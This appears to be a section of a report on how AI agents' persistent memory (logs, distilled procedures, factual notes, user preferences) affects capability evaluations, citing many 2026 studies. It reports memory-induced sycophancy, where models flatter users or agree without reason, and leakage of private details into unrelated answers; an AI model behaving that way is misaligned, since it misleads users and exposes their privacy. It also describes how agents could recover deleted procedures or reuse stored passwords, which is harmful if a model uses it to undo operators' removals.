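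An average over unfamiliar tasks can understate how much a log helps. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, trajectories increased the number of solved tasks by five out of 491, but in the warehouse a log raised success at repeating a route from 15% to 100%. Evaluators who want to know whether an agent can do a particular dangerous task therefore need to consider whether its store contains a log of someone doing that task.

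### Four levels of compression

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Compression Spectrum*, arrange the products of distillation by how much they shorten the original log. Applied to the sales agent's failed run in March, their four levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | Compression | The March run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, raw trace | 1:1 | Every query, result and error message |
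| 1, episodic memory | About 5–20 times | In March, the sales total was too high because the query left out refunds |
| 2, procedural skill | About 50–500 times | Narrow the gap to one day, then check refunds, duplicates and dates |
| 3, declarative rule | 1,000 times or more | Check totals against an independent record before reporting them |

For a full log of 40,000 tokens, the Level 1 record would take up 2,000–8,000 tokens, the procedure 80–800 and the rule at most 40. The shorter forms apply to more situations but give less specific help. The Level 1 record helps if refunds are missing again, while the procedure also covers other causes of a mismatch. The rule applies to any report, but an agent with only the rule still has to work out how to find the error.

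A single log may not contain everything that goes into a procedure. The agent could learn from the March run to check for missing refunds, but the steps about duplicates and dates would have to come from other logs or from the model's existing knowledge. The levels do not form a fixed sequence, because a model can turn a full log directly into a rule. They also do not separate the kinds of persisted state, since one of Zhang, Wang and colleagues' examples of a Level 1 memory records both a request for revenue analysis and the user's preference for tables.

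They argue for compression partly because it saves space. They estimate that an agent could reduce a thousand 500-token records, or half a million tokens, to about 5,000 tokens of procedures or 500 tokens of rules. But compressing a log does not always shorten the prompt. In the warehouse, the harness loaded one summary of all 100 cases at every step, which used 588 million tokens per 100 cases with four demonstrations each. Retrieving the matching part of a log used 35 million.

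Zhang, Wang and colleagues also argue that more compressed knowledge transfers better. They base this on comparisons from separate studies and acknowledge that nobody had run an experiment that varied only compression. Kim and colleagues' comparison of four formats comes close to such an experiment and supports the claim for unfamiliar tasks. The warehouse results suggest that the claim does not hold for tasks that closely resemble the logs.

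The quality of the distillation matters as well as its level. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) compared raw logs with notes that several published methods had distilled from them. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 90% with all the logs and at most 85% with distilled notes. But in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with one set of notes and at most 70% with logs.

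The notes became worse when a model updated them repeatedly. GPT-5.4 could solve 19 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI family without any memory. It then went through the set several times, updating its notes after each puzzle with the correct solution in view. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of them. When it instead distilled all the solutions in a single update, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the damage came from repeated rewriting. On a set of 33 puzzles, average success over ten runs fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

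Zhang, Lin and colleagues again tested GPT-5.4 on puzzles, this time restricting what it could do at each update. The table shows its success at the end.

| How the model updated its notes | Success |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Added new notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added or deleted notes without editing them | 64.0% |
| Added new notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
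| Kept the raw logs and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

Each rewrite works from notes that earlier rewrites have already shortened, so mistakes accumulate and lost details do not return. The model sometimes merged lessons from different types of puzzle or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Hiding the old notes kept their mistakes from influencing the new notes, but the model still succeeded less often than with raw logs because the first distillation had already lost information.

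Stronger models had the same problem. Four coding agents with full control over their memory all improved at first and then declined over 400 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 started at 40%, peaked at 58% and finished at 48%, still better than without memory. A larger store of experience can therefore leave an agent less capable than a smaller one, so the size of a store is a poor measure of how much it helps.

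### Recovering deleted state

An operator who deletes a procedure but keeps the logs behind it leaves the agent with the material to write another. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Skill*, did not set out to study deletion, but they tested how well a model can build a skill package from a fixed set of stored logs. Their method has three steps:

1. An agent attempts 200 spreadsheet tasks, and the harness stores each log and whether the attempt succeeded.
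2. Many copies of the model work in parallel, each reading one log and proposing a change to the package. For a failed attempt, the model can also inspect the files, compare the output with the correct answer and test a possible fix.
3. The model merges the proposals in several rounds. It favours lessons that recur across logs and discards those that appear peculiar to one.

Logs of failed attempts alone can be enough to improve an agent's performance. Qwen3.5-122B solved 27.7% of new spreadsheet tasks with no package and 26.2% with one it had written from general knowledge. After it revised that package using only its failed attempts, it solved 49.0%, about as many as with a human-written package (48.3%). A package that the smaller Qwen3.5-35B distilled from its own failures raised the larger model's success on these tasks by only one point.

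Ni and colleagues also measured how long distillation took when it started from the human-written package. Processing the failed attempts in parallel took about three minutes, and the larger model solved 65.8% of tasks with the resulting package. Processing them one at a time took about an hour and gave 61.8%. Processing them in batches of four took about 15 minutes and gave 59.0%.

Without existing logs to distill, SimSkill explored for 80 hours, or about 17 minutes for each procedure or factual page it added. This includes the time spent attempting tasks, which distillation from existing logs avoids. The comparison with the three-minute figure is loose because the tasks and models differ, and because that figure covers a single package and depends on many copies of the model working at once. Outside a simulator, distilling existing logs could save much more time. The sales agent needed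 six months to accumulate logs of six monthly reports, and faster computers would not have sped this up.

The agent may be able to recover deleted code directly from its log, without distilling anything. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, SimSkill keeps the scripts from every attempt, including failed ones, along with the attempt's log. A script deleted from a skill package would therefore still be in the log. Written procedures can also survive deletion if the log includes everything that entered the context window. Any session in which the sales agent used its tracing procedure would then leave a full copy of the procedure in the log.

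If the logs are deleted instead, the procedures can still work. SimSkill does not normally reread its raw logs during a task, so its procedures would keep working without them. Trace2Skill's packages also work without the logs, even for a model that did not produce the packages. The larger model was given only the package that had helped it so little with spreadsheet tasks, and its score on WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark of questions about tables, rose from 23.7% to 81.4%.

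| What the operator deletes | What remains | What the sales agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The tracing procedure | Logs of the runs behind it | Write a similar procedure, or copy the old one if a log contains it |
| The reconciliation script | The log of the session in which the agent wrote it | Copy the script from the log |
| All logs | The procedure and the script | Use both as before, but not check them against the original runs |
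| All of these | The model, the harness and any other notes | Learn again from new work |

Distilling the logs a second time would probably produce a different procedure, and possibly a better one, since the result depends on how the model groups the logs. In ALFWorld, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that notes distilled from all the logs at once led to success rates 17–38 points higher than notes updated in small batches. If the sales agent had revised its procedure month by month, deleting that procedure and distilling all six months of logs together could produce a better one.

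Logs can also become more useful as better models become available to distil them. In MCMA, the harness retrieves relevant logs when a task begins, and a small separate model distils them. The agent succeeded in 83.6% of ALFWorld tasks in new rooms when it used the small model before it was trained to distil logs, 86.6% when it used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead, and about 90% when it used the trained small model. An agent built this way can benefit from a procedure that is never in its store, so an inspector who searched the store for procedures would underestimate what the agent could do.

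### Losing the link to the source

To remove a log's influence completely, an operator would have to delete both the log and everything a model had derived from it. This is difficult because a summary is new text. Unless the harness adds a reference, nothing connects the sales agent's note about refunds to the log of the March run. Merging makes the connection harder to trace, since one sentence may combine lessons from ten logs. If the model then rewrites that sentence in place, it also deletes the earlier versions that someone could have used to reconstruct its history. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* observes that existing stores often keep a claim but omit its source, the period for which it holds and how certain it is.

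*Use and Disuse* (2026) follows two memories from ALFWorld through this process. One began as a specific operation with a desk lamp. Updates added confirmations from tasks with different kinds of object, and a later version stated the lesson without listing them. The other memory recorded a task with a remote control, including where the agent had put it. This shrank to an entry in a list of completed tasks, and then its details disappeared. The lesson about the lamp ended up with more evidence behind it, but a reader of the note could not have identified that evidence.

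Suppose an accountant discovers in July that the March ledger was incomplete and that the sales agent had misdiagnosed the problem. The operator deletes the March log, but the tracing procedure still begins with a check for missing refunds. Searching the store for "March" would not find the procedure, so someone would have to read the whole store and judge which items depended on the mistake. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that correcting or deleting a source can leave material derived from it unchanged, and recommends keeping links from that material to the supporting logs.

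SimSkill shows that a harness can keep at least some of these links. Each of its factual pages has a field for sources. For example, the page on traffic equilibrium lists the agent's report and the critic's feedback from one attempt on 23 July 2026. An operator who deleted the log of that attempt could search for every page that cited it. Procedures are harder to trace because their standard header contains only a name and a description. But pages and procedures link to each other, and a shared log records every change to either.

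Links show which items depend on a faulty log, but the operator still has to decide what to do with those items. If one of the ten logs behind the tracing procedure is wrong, deleting the procedure discards what the agent learned from the other nine, while keeping it may preserve the error. The operator could have a model distil the procedure again from the nine sound logs, but only if they are still in the store. While those logs remain, the agent can also use them to restore a procedure that the operator wanted to remove permanently.

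## Factual notes

A model can also distil its logs into factual notes, such as the sales agent's note that the database keeps refunds in a separate table. Unlike a procedure, a fact doesn't tell the agent what to do. How much it adds to the agent's capability depends on whether the task requires it and whether the agent could have found it without the note.

### Users, environments and general knowledge

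Factual notes cover three subjects.

- Facts about a user settle what the right result is for that person. If the finance director is responsible only for Europe, an agent that doesn't know this may write a competent report on the wrong regions. Du gives the example of a medical triage agent, for which a missed allergy record could be life-threatening. RecMem's stored facts are mostly of this kind.
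- Facts about a working environment include where files are, how a system is configured and what the agent has already tried. Du describes a debugging assistant without memory that works out the same directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Notes save such an agent time, and they sometimes let it reach something it would never have found.
- General domain knowledge holds in many environments. An example is that accountants usually record a sale on delivery, even if the customer pays later. As with learned procedures, such notes help mainly with specialist conventions that the model's weights may not contain. SimSkill's factual pages come close to this kind, since they apply to any project in the same traffic simulator.

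In the warehouse experiment by Tang and colleagues, a summary of locations and routes helped the robot repeat a task, but general knowledge about navigation did not.

### Local ability and general skill

Suppose the finance director asks an agent for a comparison with sales in 2019. The company has moved its old orders to an archive server, and no document the agent can read gives the server's name. The agent can query a database and compare two years, but it fails because it can't find the data. A note naming the server makes the task possible. The note does not improve the agent's queries or arithmetic, and it is useless at any other company.

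If the comparison is one of 100 test tasks, the note raises success on that task from 0% to 100% and the average by one percentage point. A learned procedure that raised success on every task by one percentage point would raise the average by the same amount. To tell the note's local ability from the procedure's general skill, evaluators would have to look at results on single tasks and on tasks from other environments.

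A simple model shows when a fact matters. Let $n$ be the share of tasks that require the fact, $d$ the chance that the agent discovers it during the task, and $s$ the chance that the agent completes the task once it knows the fact. Without the note, the agent succeeds on these tasks at a rate of $ds$. With a correct note that it always retrieves, it succeeds at a rate of $s$. The gain over all tasks is therefore

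$$\Delta = n(1-d)s$$

For the archive server, $n$ is 0.01, $d$ is 0 and $s$ is 1, which gives the gain of one point. If the server's name were in a file the agent normally reads, $d$ would be close to 1 and the note would only save time. If the agent couldn't compare two years of sales, $s$ would be close to 0 and the note would be useless.

### Passwords and access keys

Suppose the archive also requires a password, which someone gave the agent in May and the agent saved. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify a memorized access key as factual knowledge, but using the password also gives the agent an affordance, because the server now accepts its queries. A credential can therefore have the largest possible effect on a task, with $d$ near 0 and $s$ near 1, without changing the agent's skills.

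Whether the note works also depends on the server's administrator, who can cancel the password without touching the store. Deleting the note is a less reliable way to end access, since the log of the May session may contain a copy.

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) indicates how much web access alone can improve an agent's results on programming tasks. The researchers ran Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 344 tasks from public software projects. With unrestricted web access and no memory, the agent solved 93.3% of them, often by finding the published fix online. With the same model and tasks, it solved 73.2% when the researchers prohibited looking up fixes and blocked search engines and code-hosting sites.

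*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is designed so that facts in documents can extend what an agent is able to do in a database. The agent serves simulated customers of a fictional bank. It starts with 14 tools, and another 51 appear only in the bank's documents. To use one of these, such as a tool for changing an account, the agent has to find the tool's name and required inputs, then call it with them.

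### Knowledge bases for customer service

The bank has 698 documents on its products, rules and tools. The agent has 97 tasks, such as helping a customer who has lost a wallet with several cards, and in each it must leave the database in the correct final state. Shi and colleagues varied how the agent got the documents.

| Access to documents | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|
| None | About 2%, average of the models |
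| Agent searches with shell commands | 19.2% average, 25.5% best (GPT-5.2) |
| All documents in the context window | About 12% best (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Only the documents the task requires | 32.2% average, 39.7% best (Claude Opus 4.5) |

The 2% success rate without documents matches the two tasks that only check whether the agent makes up information it doesn't have, so agents could do almost none of the real work without the documents. Missing facts were only part of the problem, because the best model still failed in 60% of attempts when it had every document it needed. Irrelevant facts also lowered success rates. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each succeeded about a third of the time with only the required documents in context, and at most about 12% of the time with the entire knowledge base in context.

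People and models wrote these documents in advance, and many contain procedures as well as facts. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested agents at the same bank, but these agents wrote their own notes. Each agent went through the full set of 97 tasks four times. After each conversation, it could store a lesson about what to do in a given situation. In one condition, the agent found out only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The baseline agent could search the bank's documents but kept nothing between attempts.

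Over all four rounds, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% when it learned only the outcome, and 17.0% with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. The lessons are closer to learned procedures than to plain facts. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, so an independent test would be useful.

The first round helps show whether lessons from some tasks improve performance on others, because by its last tasks an agent's store already held lessons from most of the rest. If these had taught the agent general banking skills, it should have done better than the baseline in that round. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round, against a baseline of 6, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26, against 22. These differences are small and could be chance. By the fourth round, the two models solved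 23 and 48 tasks, so most of the gain came from lessons about the same task. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task in the benchmark tends to depend on its own decisive rule.

The lessons carried over between models. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 31.4% with notes written by Mistral Large. Notes can thus be useful to any agent that works at this bank, though they might not help at a second bank, which neither study tested.

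### Repository notes for coding agents

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a folder with a record of all changes. Many repositories now include a file of notes for coding agents, called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md depending on the agent, which covers the layout of the code, the tools to use and the project's conventions. Four experiments in 2026 tested whether such files, or notes from earlier work in the repository, help agents complete programming tasks.

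*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compares notes by the project's developers, model-generated notes and no notes on 138 tasks from 12 little-known repositories. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tests developers' notes on up to 17 tasks from three repositories. *VibeMemBench* (2026) uses 111 tasks from 90 repositories to test lessons from earlier tasks in the same repository, including the cause of a bug and how the agent fixed it. MemDev-Bench also uses earlier work in the same repository. The MemDev-Bench results below are for a memory system called A-Mem, on 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory.

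| Experiment | Model | Solved without notes | Solved with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' notes | Average of four | 59.6% | 62.0% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, generated notes | Average of four | 59.6% | 57.8% |
| Khatri, whole file in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| Khatri, whole file in context | GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% |
| *VibeMemBench*, largest gain | Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8% | 74.3% |
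| *VibeMemBench*, smallest gain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, related earlier tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.3% | 40.4% |

These gains are much smaller than those at the bank, and several could be zero, even though VibeMemBench favours memory by including only tasks on which the lessons had already helped a reference model. With five other models, the gains ranged from zero to 4.5 points, and the margin of error included zero every time. Adding unrelated everyday sentences left success slightly below the baseline, so the small gains don't seem to come from extra text. Four existing memory systems that had to build and select the notes themselves failed to beat the baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of system and model.

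This is probably because a coding agent can discover most of these facts itself, so $d$ is already high. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting all other documentation from the repositories. Generated notes then improved success by 2.7% on average with three of the agents, because the notes had largely repeated what the agent could read elsewhere. Even the code overviews in many of the notes did not help agents find the relevant files sooner.

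Lack of skill also limited the agent. Khatri examined tasks on which the agent had failed only a few of the final tests, where one more fact seemed most likely to help. In one, the software had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure instead. Nothing in the notes would have corrected this. However, the experiment was too small to be conclusive, since it would have missed even a true 30-point effect almost half the time.

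Repository notes change how agents work. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the notes mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more files. Generated notes raised costs by 20–23%. The notes in one of Khatri's repositories included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. The comparison covered only five tasks, so it is more a plausible example of a useful fact than a reliable measurement.

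None of the four experiments moved notes to a different repository. A test command or file location noted in one repository would rarely be correct in another, but a lesson about a common type of bug might still help.

### Stale and wrong notes

A note can become false when what it describes changes. If the company started recording refunds in the orders table as well as in the separate refunds table, the sales agent would follow its old note, subtract them twice, and produce a plausible but incorrect total. An expired password is less dangerous because the server rejects it, so the agent can tell something is wrong.

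After a new fact is added to the store, a search can still return the old one. If one note names Anna as the warehouse manager and a later one names Ben, a question about the warehouse manager matches both equally well. *StaleBench* (2026) tested this with real facts that had changed over time, and the search returned the outdated version first in 53% of cases, about as often as chance would. The rest of the retrieved text also affects the model's accuracy. Two search methods returned the same top result for all 468 questions, yet accuracy differed by 65.6 points when the notes had no visible dates.

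*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the harm from a single obsolete note. The model Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly when given the current fact and an unrelated note. When an older version of the fact replaced the unrelated note, it answered only 33 correctly, even though the prompt still included the current fact and identified it as newer. Qwen3's score fell from 74 to 65. Training may explain part of this effect. In one example, the "current" note credits *The Marriage of Figaro* to Thomas Kyd, and the older one names its real author, Pierre Beaumarchais. If a model had learned the real author in training, that could also have led it to choose the older note.

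Old notes can also lead agents to take the wrong action. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) measures how often agents still try commands that have stopped working partway through. Persistent memory reduced these outdated calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B and from 0.93 to 0.44 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but increased them from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Persistent memory can therefore help an agent keep up with changes or keep it relying on outdated information, depending on how the model updates its notes.

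An agent can also recognize that a note is out of date but fail to act on the change. *When Memory Lies* (2026) describes a test for this in a game where an agent crosses an 8×8 grid of ice and holes using notes about each square. The researchers change some squares, ask the model which notes are now wrong, and then let it cross with all the notes, a filtered set or none. *STALE* (2026) examined the same problem using 400 scenarios involving facts about users. Models that recognized an outdated memory did not necessarily act on the new information, and questions that assumed the old fact often misled them. They had particular trouble when one change made other notes false, such as when a user moves to another city and a different office becomes the nearest.

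Chen and colleagues measured how often memory helped and how often it hurt on programming tasks. With A-Mem and a history of related tasks, memory turned failure into success in 11.4% of cases and success into failure in 6.3%. Adding unrelated tasks from the same repository changed these figures to 10.4% and 7.6%, which cut the net gain from 5.1 percentage points to 2.8. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to agents reusing a memory without checking whether it applied to the new task.

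### Facts and inability arguments

People could reasonably disagree about whether such facts should count in an inability argument. The case for counting them is that harm happens in particular environments. Someone who wants to steal a company's sales records needs access to one archive, and general skill at breaking into servers is only one way to get it. If the sales agent has the password, the claim that it cannot read the archive is false. Agents can also pick up such facts during ordinary work, without anyone planning it.

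The argument against counting a saved password as capability is that the model is no more able than before. It would have done equally well on its first day if a user had typed the password into the prompt, and a person with the password could read the archive without any AI. There is also a practical objection, which is that almost every protected system has a password that opens it. If evaluators had to assume that an agent might know any fact, they could make hardly any claims about what it can't do. The obvious remedy for a leaked password is to change it, which requires no change to the model.

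Whether a stored fact counts as capability depends on the claim being tested. A password to one server is irrelevant to the claim that a model cannot find unknown flaws in software, because that claim is about a general skill. But the password would refute the claim that a deployed agent cannot read an archive on that server. Domain knowledge can matter to both kinds of claim, because a fact that supplies the missing step in a dangerous method would help the agent wherever it worked.

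Evaluators can avoid guessing what an agent will learn by giving it all the facts and credentials a harmful task requires and seeing whether it still fails. This adapts a condition in which Shi and colleagues supplied every required document. Consistent failure would be good evidence that factual notes alone can't make the agent dangerous at that task, although stored procedures or code still might. The evaluators would need to know which facts the task requires, which is why Shi and colleagues had two reviewers check each set of documents. If the agent succeeds, the argument that it can't do the task depends on keeping those facts from it, and the operator has to show that neither its store nor its logs contain them.

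## User preferences and the personalization users value

Unlike a password, a user preference rarely lets an agent do anything new. The layout preference in the sales agent's store mainly saves the finance director from asking for the same layout every month.

### How a preference acts

A model can answer most requests in many acceptable ways, and a preference makes it more likely to choose some of them. Suppose the sales report involves ten independent choices with two options each, such as whether the regional table goes first or last. A fresh agent that chose at random would have a $2^{-10}$ chance, or about one in a thousand, of matching all ten of the director's preferences. An agent with all ten stored could match them every time.

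A test that counts only the reports the director accepts unchanged would therefore show an increase from 0.1% to 100%, even though the agent could write every version of the report from the start. A test of whether the totals are correct would show no change. Evaluators making an inability argument need the second kind of test, in which success does not depend on who the user is. Someone who wants a particular version of a harmful output can describe it in the request, so a stored preference adds little.

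Some stored items look like preferences but also record facts about the working environment. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets programmers review what a coding agent stores. One stored item in their illustrative example is "Use pnpm, never npm", which refers to two programs for installing software components. The item is only a preference if the project works with either program, but it also records a fact about the environment if the project works with only one.

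Other items in the same memory store affect whether the result is correct. One is the rule that the shop stores prices as whole cents, which the agent breaks in the example by entering a $12.50 order as 12.5 instead of 1250. Another item is an instruction to recompute every order total on the server and never trust the total that the customer's device submits. This security lesson would help in any online shop.

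A preference can also describe a working method. If the director asks the agent to always narrow a mismatch to a single day and then look for missing refunds, the store holds half of the tracing procedure as a preference. This can happen wherever users state preferences in free text, but not where they only choose from a fixed menu.

The effect of a preference also depends on how the harness uses it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that update their own stored state, distinguishes permission to store an item from the item's authority to influence later actions. A harness could store the fact that the director likes to get reports by email without treating it as permission to send one. If the harness turned that preference into a workflow rule, the agent could email confidential figures every month.

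### What personalization benchmarks measure

Most personalization benchmarks test whether a model can work out what a user wants and apply it. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 users who reveal most of their preferences indirectly, for example by asking a chatbot to polish an email that happens to mention what they like to eat. Each multiple-choice question offers four reasonable answers, only one of which suits the user. The researchers kept only questions that a model should be unable to answer correctly without the conversation history, so the benchmark measures selection almost by design.

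OpenAI's models scored 37–48%, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-5-Chat chose the right answer 45.6% of the time. Assuming it would have scored 25% without the history, its normalized gain was 20.6/75, or 27%. Shortening the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations made no significant difference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble interpreting hints about the user than finding them in a long text.

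Some correct answers may come from stereotypes. Average accuracy across the models was 48.9% when a preference fitted a stereotype of the user's background and 33.0% when it went against one. Models also confused other people's preferences with the user's. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when a conversation contained someone else's preference, such as in a message the user had pasted in.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the newest version of PersonaMem, tests whether a model notices when a user's preference changes. An earlier benchmark, PrefEval (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), has 3,000 preferences on 20 topics but does not test this, according to Jiang and colleagues' comparison. PersonaMem-v3 is built from more than a million records of social media activity, such as liking a post or scrolling past it. The records of about ten real users at a time had already been pooled and resampled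 to create synthetic users. GPT-5.5 then inferred the preferences of 200 of these synthetic users and wrote matching chats, messages and calendar entries.

The tasks include answering questions, ranking posts, replying to friends and deciding when to leave the user alone. The best of eight configurations, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, scored 53.7%, and GPT-5.5 with the full history in its context window scored 53.4%. These averages combine very different skills, including predicting which post a user will like next. GPT-5.5 inferred the "correct" preferences from people's behaviour, so they may favour that model and may not match what the people would have said they wanted.

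### Short profiles and full histories

A short profile can capture much of what a model needs to personalize its answers. For PersonaMem-v2, Jiang and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer from a history of up to 32,000 tokens. They trained another copy to read the history in sections and keep a profile of at most 2,048 tokens. The copy with the profile scored 55.2% on multiple-choice questions, slightly above the 53.8% scored by the copy with the full history. Training changed the weights of both copies, so the result compares two forms of memory but doesn't measure how much memory adds to a fixed model.

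PersonaMem-v3 makes a similar comparison without further training and with much longer histories. In the profile condition, the model read the history in chronological sections and kept a running description of the user, normally limited to 4,096 tokens. In the third condition, a commercial system called Mem0 stored short facts with dates and retrieved the few that best matched each request. The table shows percentage scores and the average number of tokens per request.

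| Task | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, profile | GPT-5.5, retrieved facts | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | 417,200 | 5,300 | 3,600 | 416,500 | 3,300 |
| All tasks | 53.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 47.7 | 51.5 |
| Personalized replies | 46.6 | 57.7 | 53.7 | 45.3 | 52.5 |
| Preferences that have changed | 73.1 | 79.7 | 56.9 | 63.7 | 67.4 |
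| Ranking posts | 33.4 | 29.8 | 25.8 | 34.3 | 32.2 |
| Finding a past item from a vague description | 48.8 | 6.2 | 25.7 | 39.4 | 25.9 |

Both models wrote better personalized replies from a profile than from the full history, even though the profile was only about 1% as long. One reason may be that most preferences are stable. Jiang and colleagues found that users kept returning to the same category in 77% of the sustained patterns of interest they analysed, so a line in a profile would stay accurate. Interest faded in 13% and was newly emerging in 8%.

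The profile failed when the model had to find a particular item, such as a post the user half remembered. GPT-5.5's score on this task fell from 48.8% to 6.2%, because a summary of someone's tastes does not include every post they have seen. An agent that could search the original records scored highest, at 55.6%. This task depends more on an episodic log than on preferences.

Larger profiles helped little. Raising GPT-5.5's profile limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens increased the share of recorded ideas that survived to the final version from 63.2% to 90.8%, but overall accuracy changed only modestly. The profile with the smallest limit had 35 lines.

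All eight configurations included some information about the user, so these scores don't measure how much a profile adds to an empty store. They suggest that replacing a long history with a page or two about the user would keep most of the benefit for everyday replies.

### Leakage between subjects and flattery

Personal material can also make answers worse. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two problems. In cross-domain leakage, the model brings a memory into a conversation where it doesn't belong. For instance, the sales agent might mention the director's knee operation in a report on regional sales. In memory-induced sycophancy, a stored belief or trait leads the model to flatter the user or agree with them without good reason. If the store recorded that the director admires the northern region's manager, the agent might avoid blaming the manager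 for a fall in sales.

In each test, a model received a question and a list of 4 to 16 memories, ten on average. Another model judged whether the memories had distorted the answer. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. Leakage was worst from memories about education and formative experiences into questions about health.

These figures greatly overstate how often such problems would occur in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made three models fail, then tried the most effective ones on three other models. People reviewed the final tests for realism, but the tests were not a sample of typical conversations. They also covered only chat, not agents that use tools. The results show that the models have these weaknesses and that a few lines of personal text are enough to trigger them.

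Ignoring all memories would prevent leakage and sycophancy but would also eliminate personalization, so the benchmark includes 100 questions for which the memories are useful. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both problems, while Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories. Across the models, avoiding the two problems was only weakly related to using helpful memories well.

How a harness stores personal material affects how a model uses it, and the effect differs between models. Jiang and colleagues tested models on three kinds of question where an assistant should hold back personal details. GPT-5.5 showed appropriate restraint 75.4% of the time with the full history and 71.0% with a profile, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 57.0% of the time with the full history and 69.9% with a profile. In cases that involved a sensitive event in the user's life, such as a divorce, Gemini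 revealed private information 36.6% of the time with the full history but only 6.5% with a profile.

The content of the stored text matters more than its length. Adding 40 sensitive posts to a profile lowered the restraint score by 2.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 5.5 points for Gemini, whereas adding 40 ordinary posts changed it by less than one point.

These experiments measure whether an answer is appropriate, which is not quite the same as whether the model can still do a task. An assistant that mentions a divorce at the wrong moment may still do arithmetic correctly. Flattery is more likely to reduce accuracy, since it can lead a model to endorse a false belief. Unrelated everyday sentences did not help the programming agents in *VibeMemBench*, so there is little reason to expect personal material to improve accuracy on tasks whose correct answer doesn't depend on the user.

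### What people want an agent to remember

When people say they want an assistant to remember them, they may mean several things. The sales agent's store could satisfy four different wishes:

| What the user values | Example | Kind of persisted state |
|---|---|---|
| Style | The regional table comes first | User preference |
| Personal facts | The director is responsible only for Europe | Factual note about the user |
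| Continuity of a project | The June report still lacks the figures for Spain | Factual note or episodic log |
| A remembered way of working | Trace a mismatch to one day before checking refunds | Learned procedure |

A short profile can hold the user's preferred style and personal facts. Continuity usually requires some record of past work, which may contain worked examples the agent can reuse. A remembered way of working is a learned procedure, even if the user calls it a preference.

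Programmers want agents to remember more than style preferences. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents, and examined their conversation logs and stored memory with them. Eleven wanted the agent to retain reusable knowledge rather than details of how it had carried out each task. One developer found more than a thousand lines in an agent's memory, many of which recorded such details. All 12 distinguished between what should apply to them personally, to one project or to a single session, and wanted to approve new memories before the agent saved them.

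Following these interviews, MemoSync prioritizes preferences, constraints, reasons for decisions, and lessons. Many lessons are learned procedures, so what the developers wanted includes some of the state most likely to add capability. The "personal" label does not separate preferences from such state either. In MemoSync it marks an item that follows one developer across projects, such as a taste in variable names or a debugging method that would help anyone.

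Zhang and colleagues then compared three ways of managing memory in an experiment with 132 people who had used AI coding tools. Each participant worked with the same agent on two web applications, one for renting apartments and one for renting cars, in two sessions each. In the automatic condition, the agent wrote up to 50 memories without asking. In the shared-file condition, the agent and the participant could both edit a notes file. In the third condition, participants used MemoSync to approve memories and choose which ones the agent would use. After each session, participants rated how closely each stored item matched what they wanted the agent to store.

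| Condition | Match with participants' wishes | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic memory | 77.6% | 47.7% |
| Shared file | 66.2% | 51.1% |
| MemoSync | 88.0% | 59.8% |

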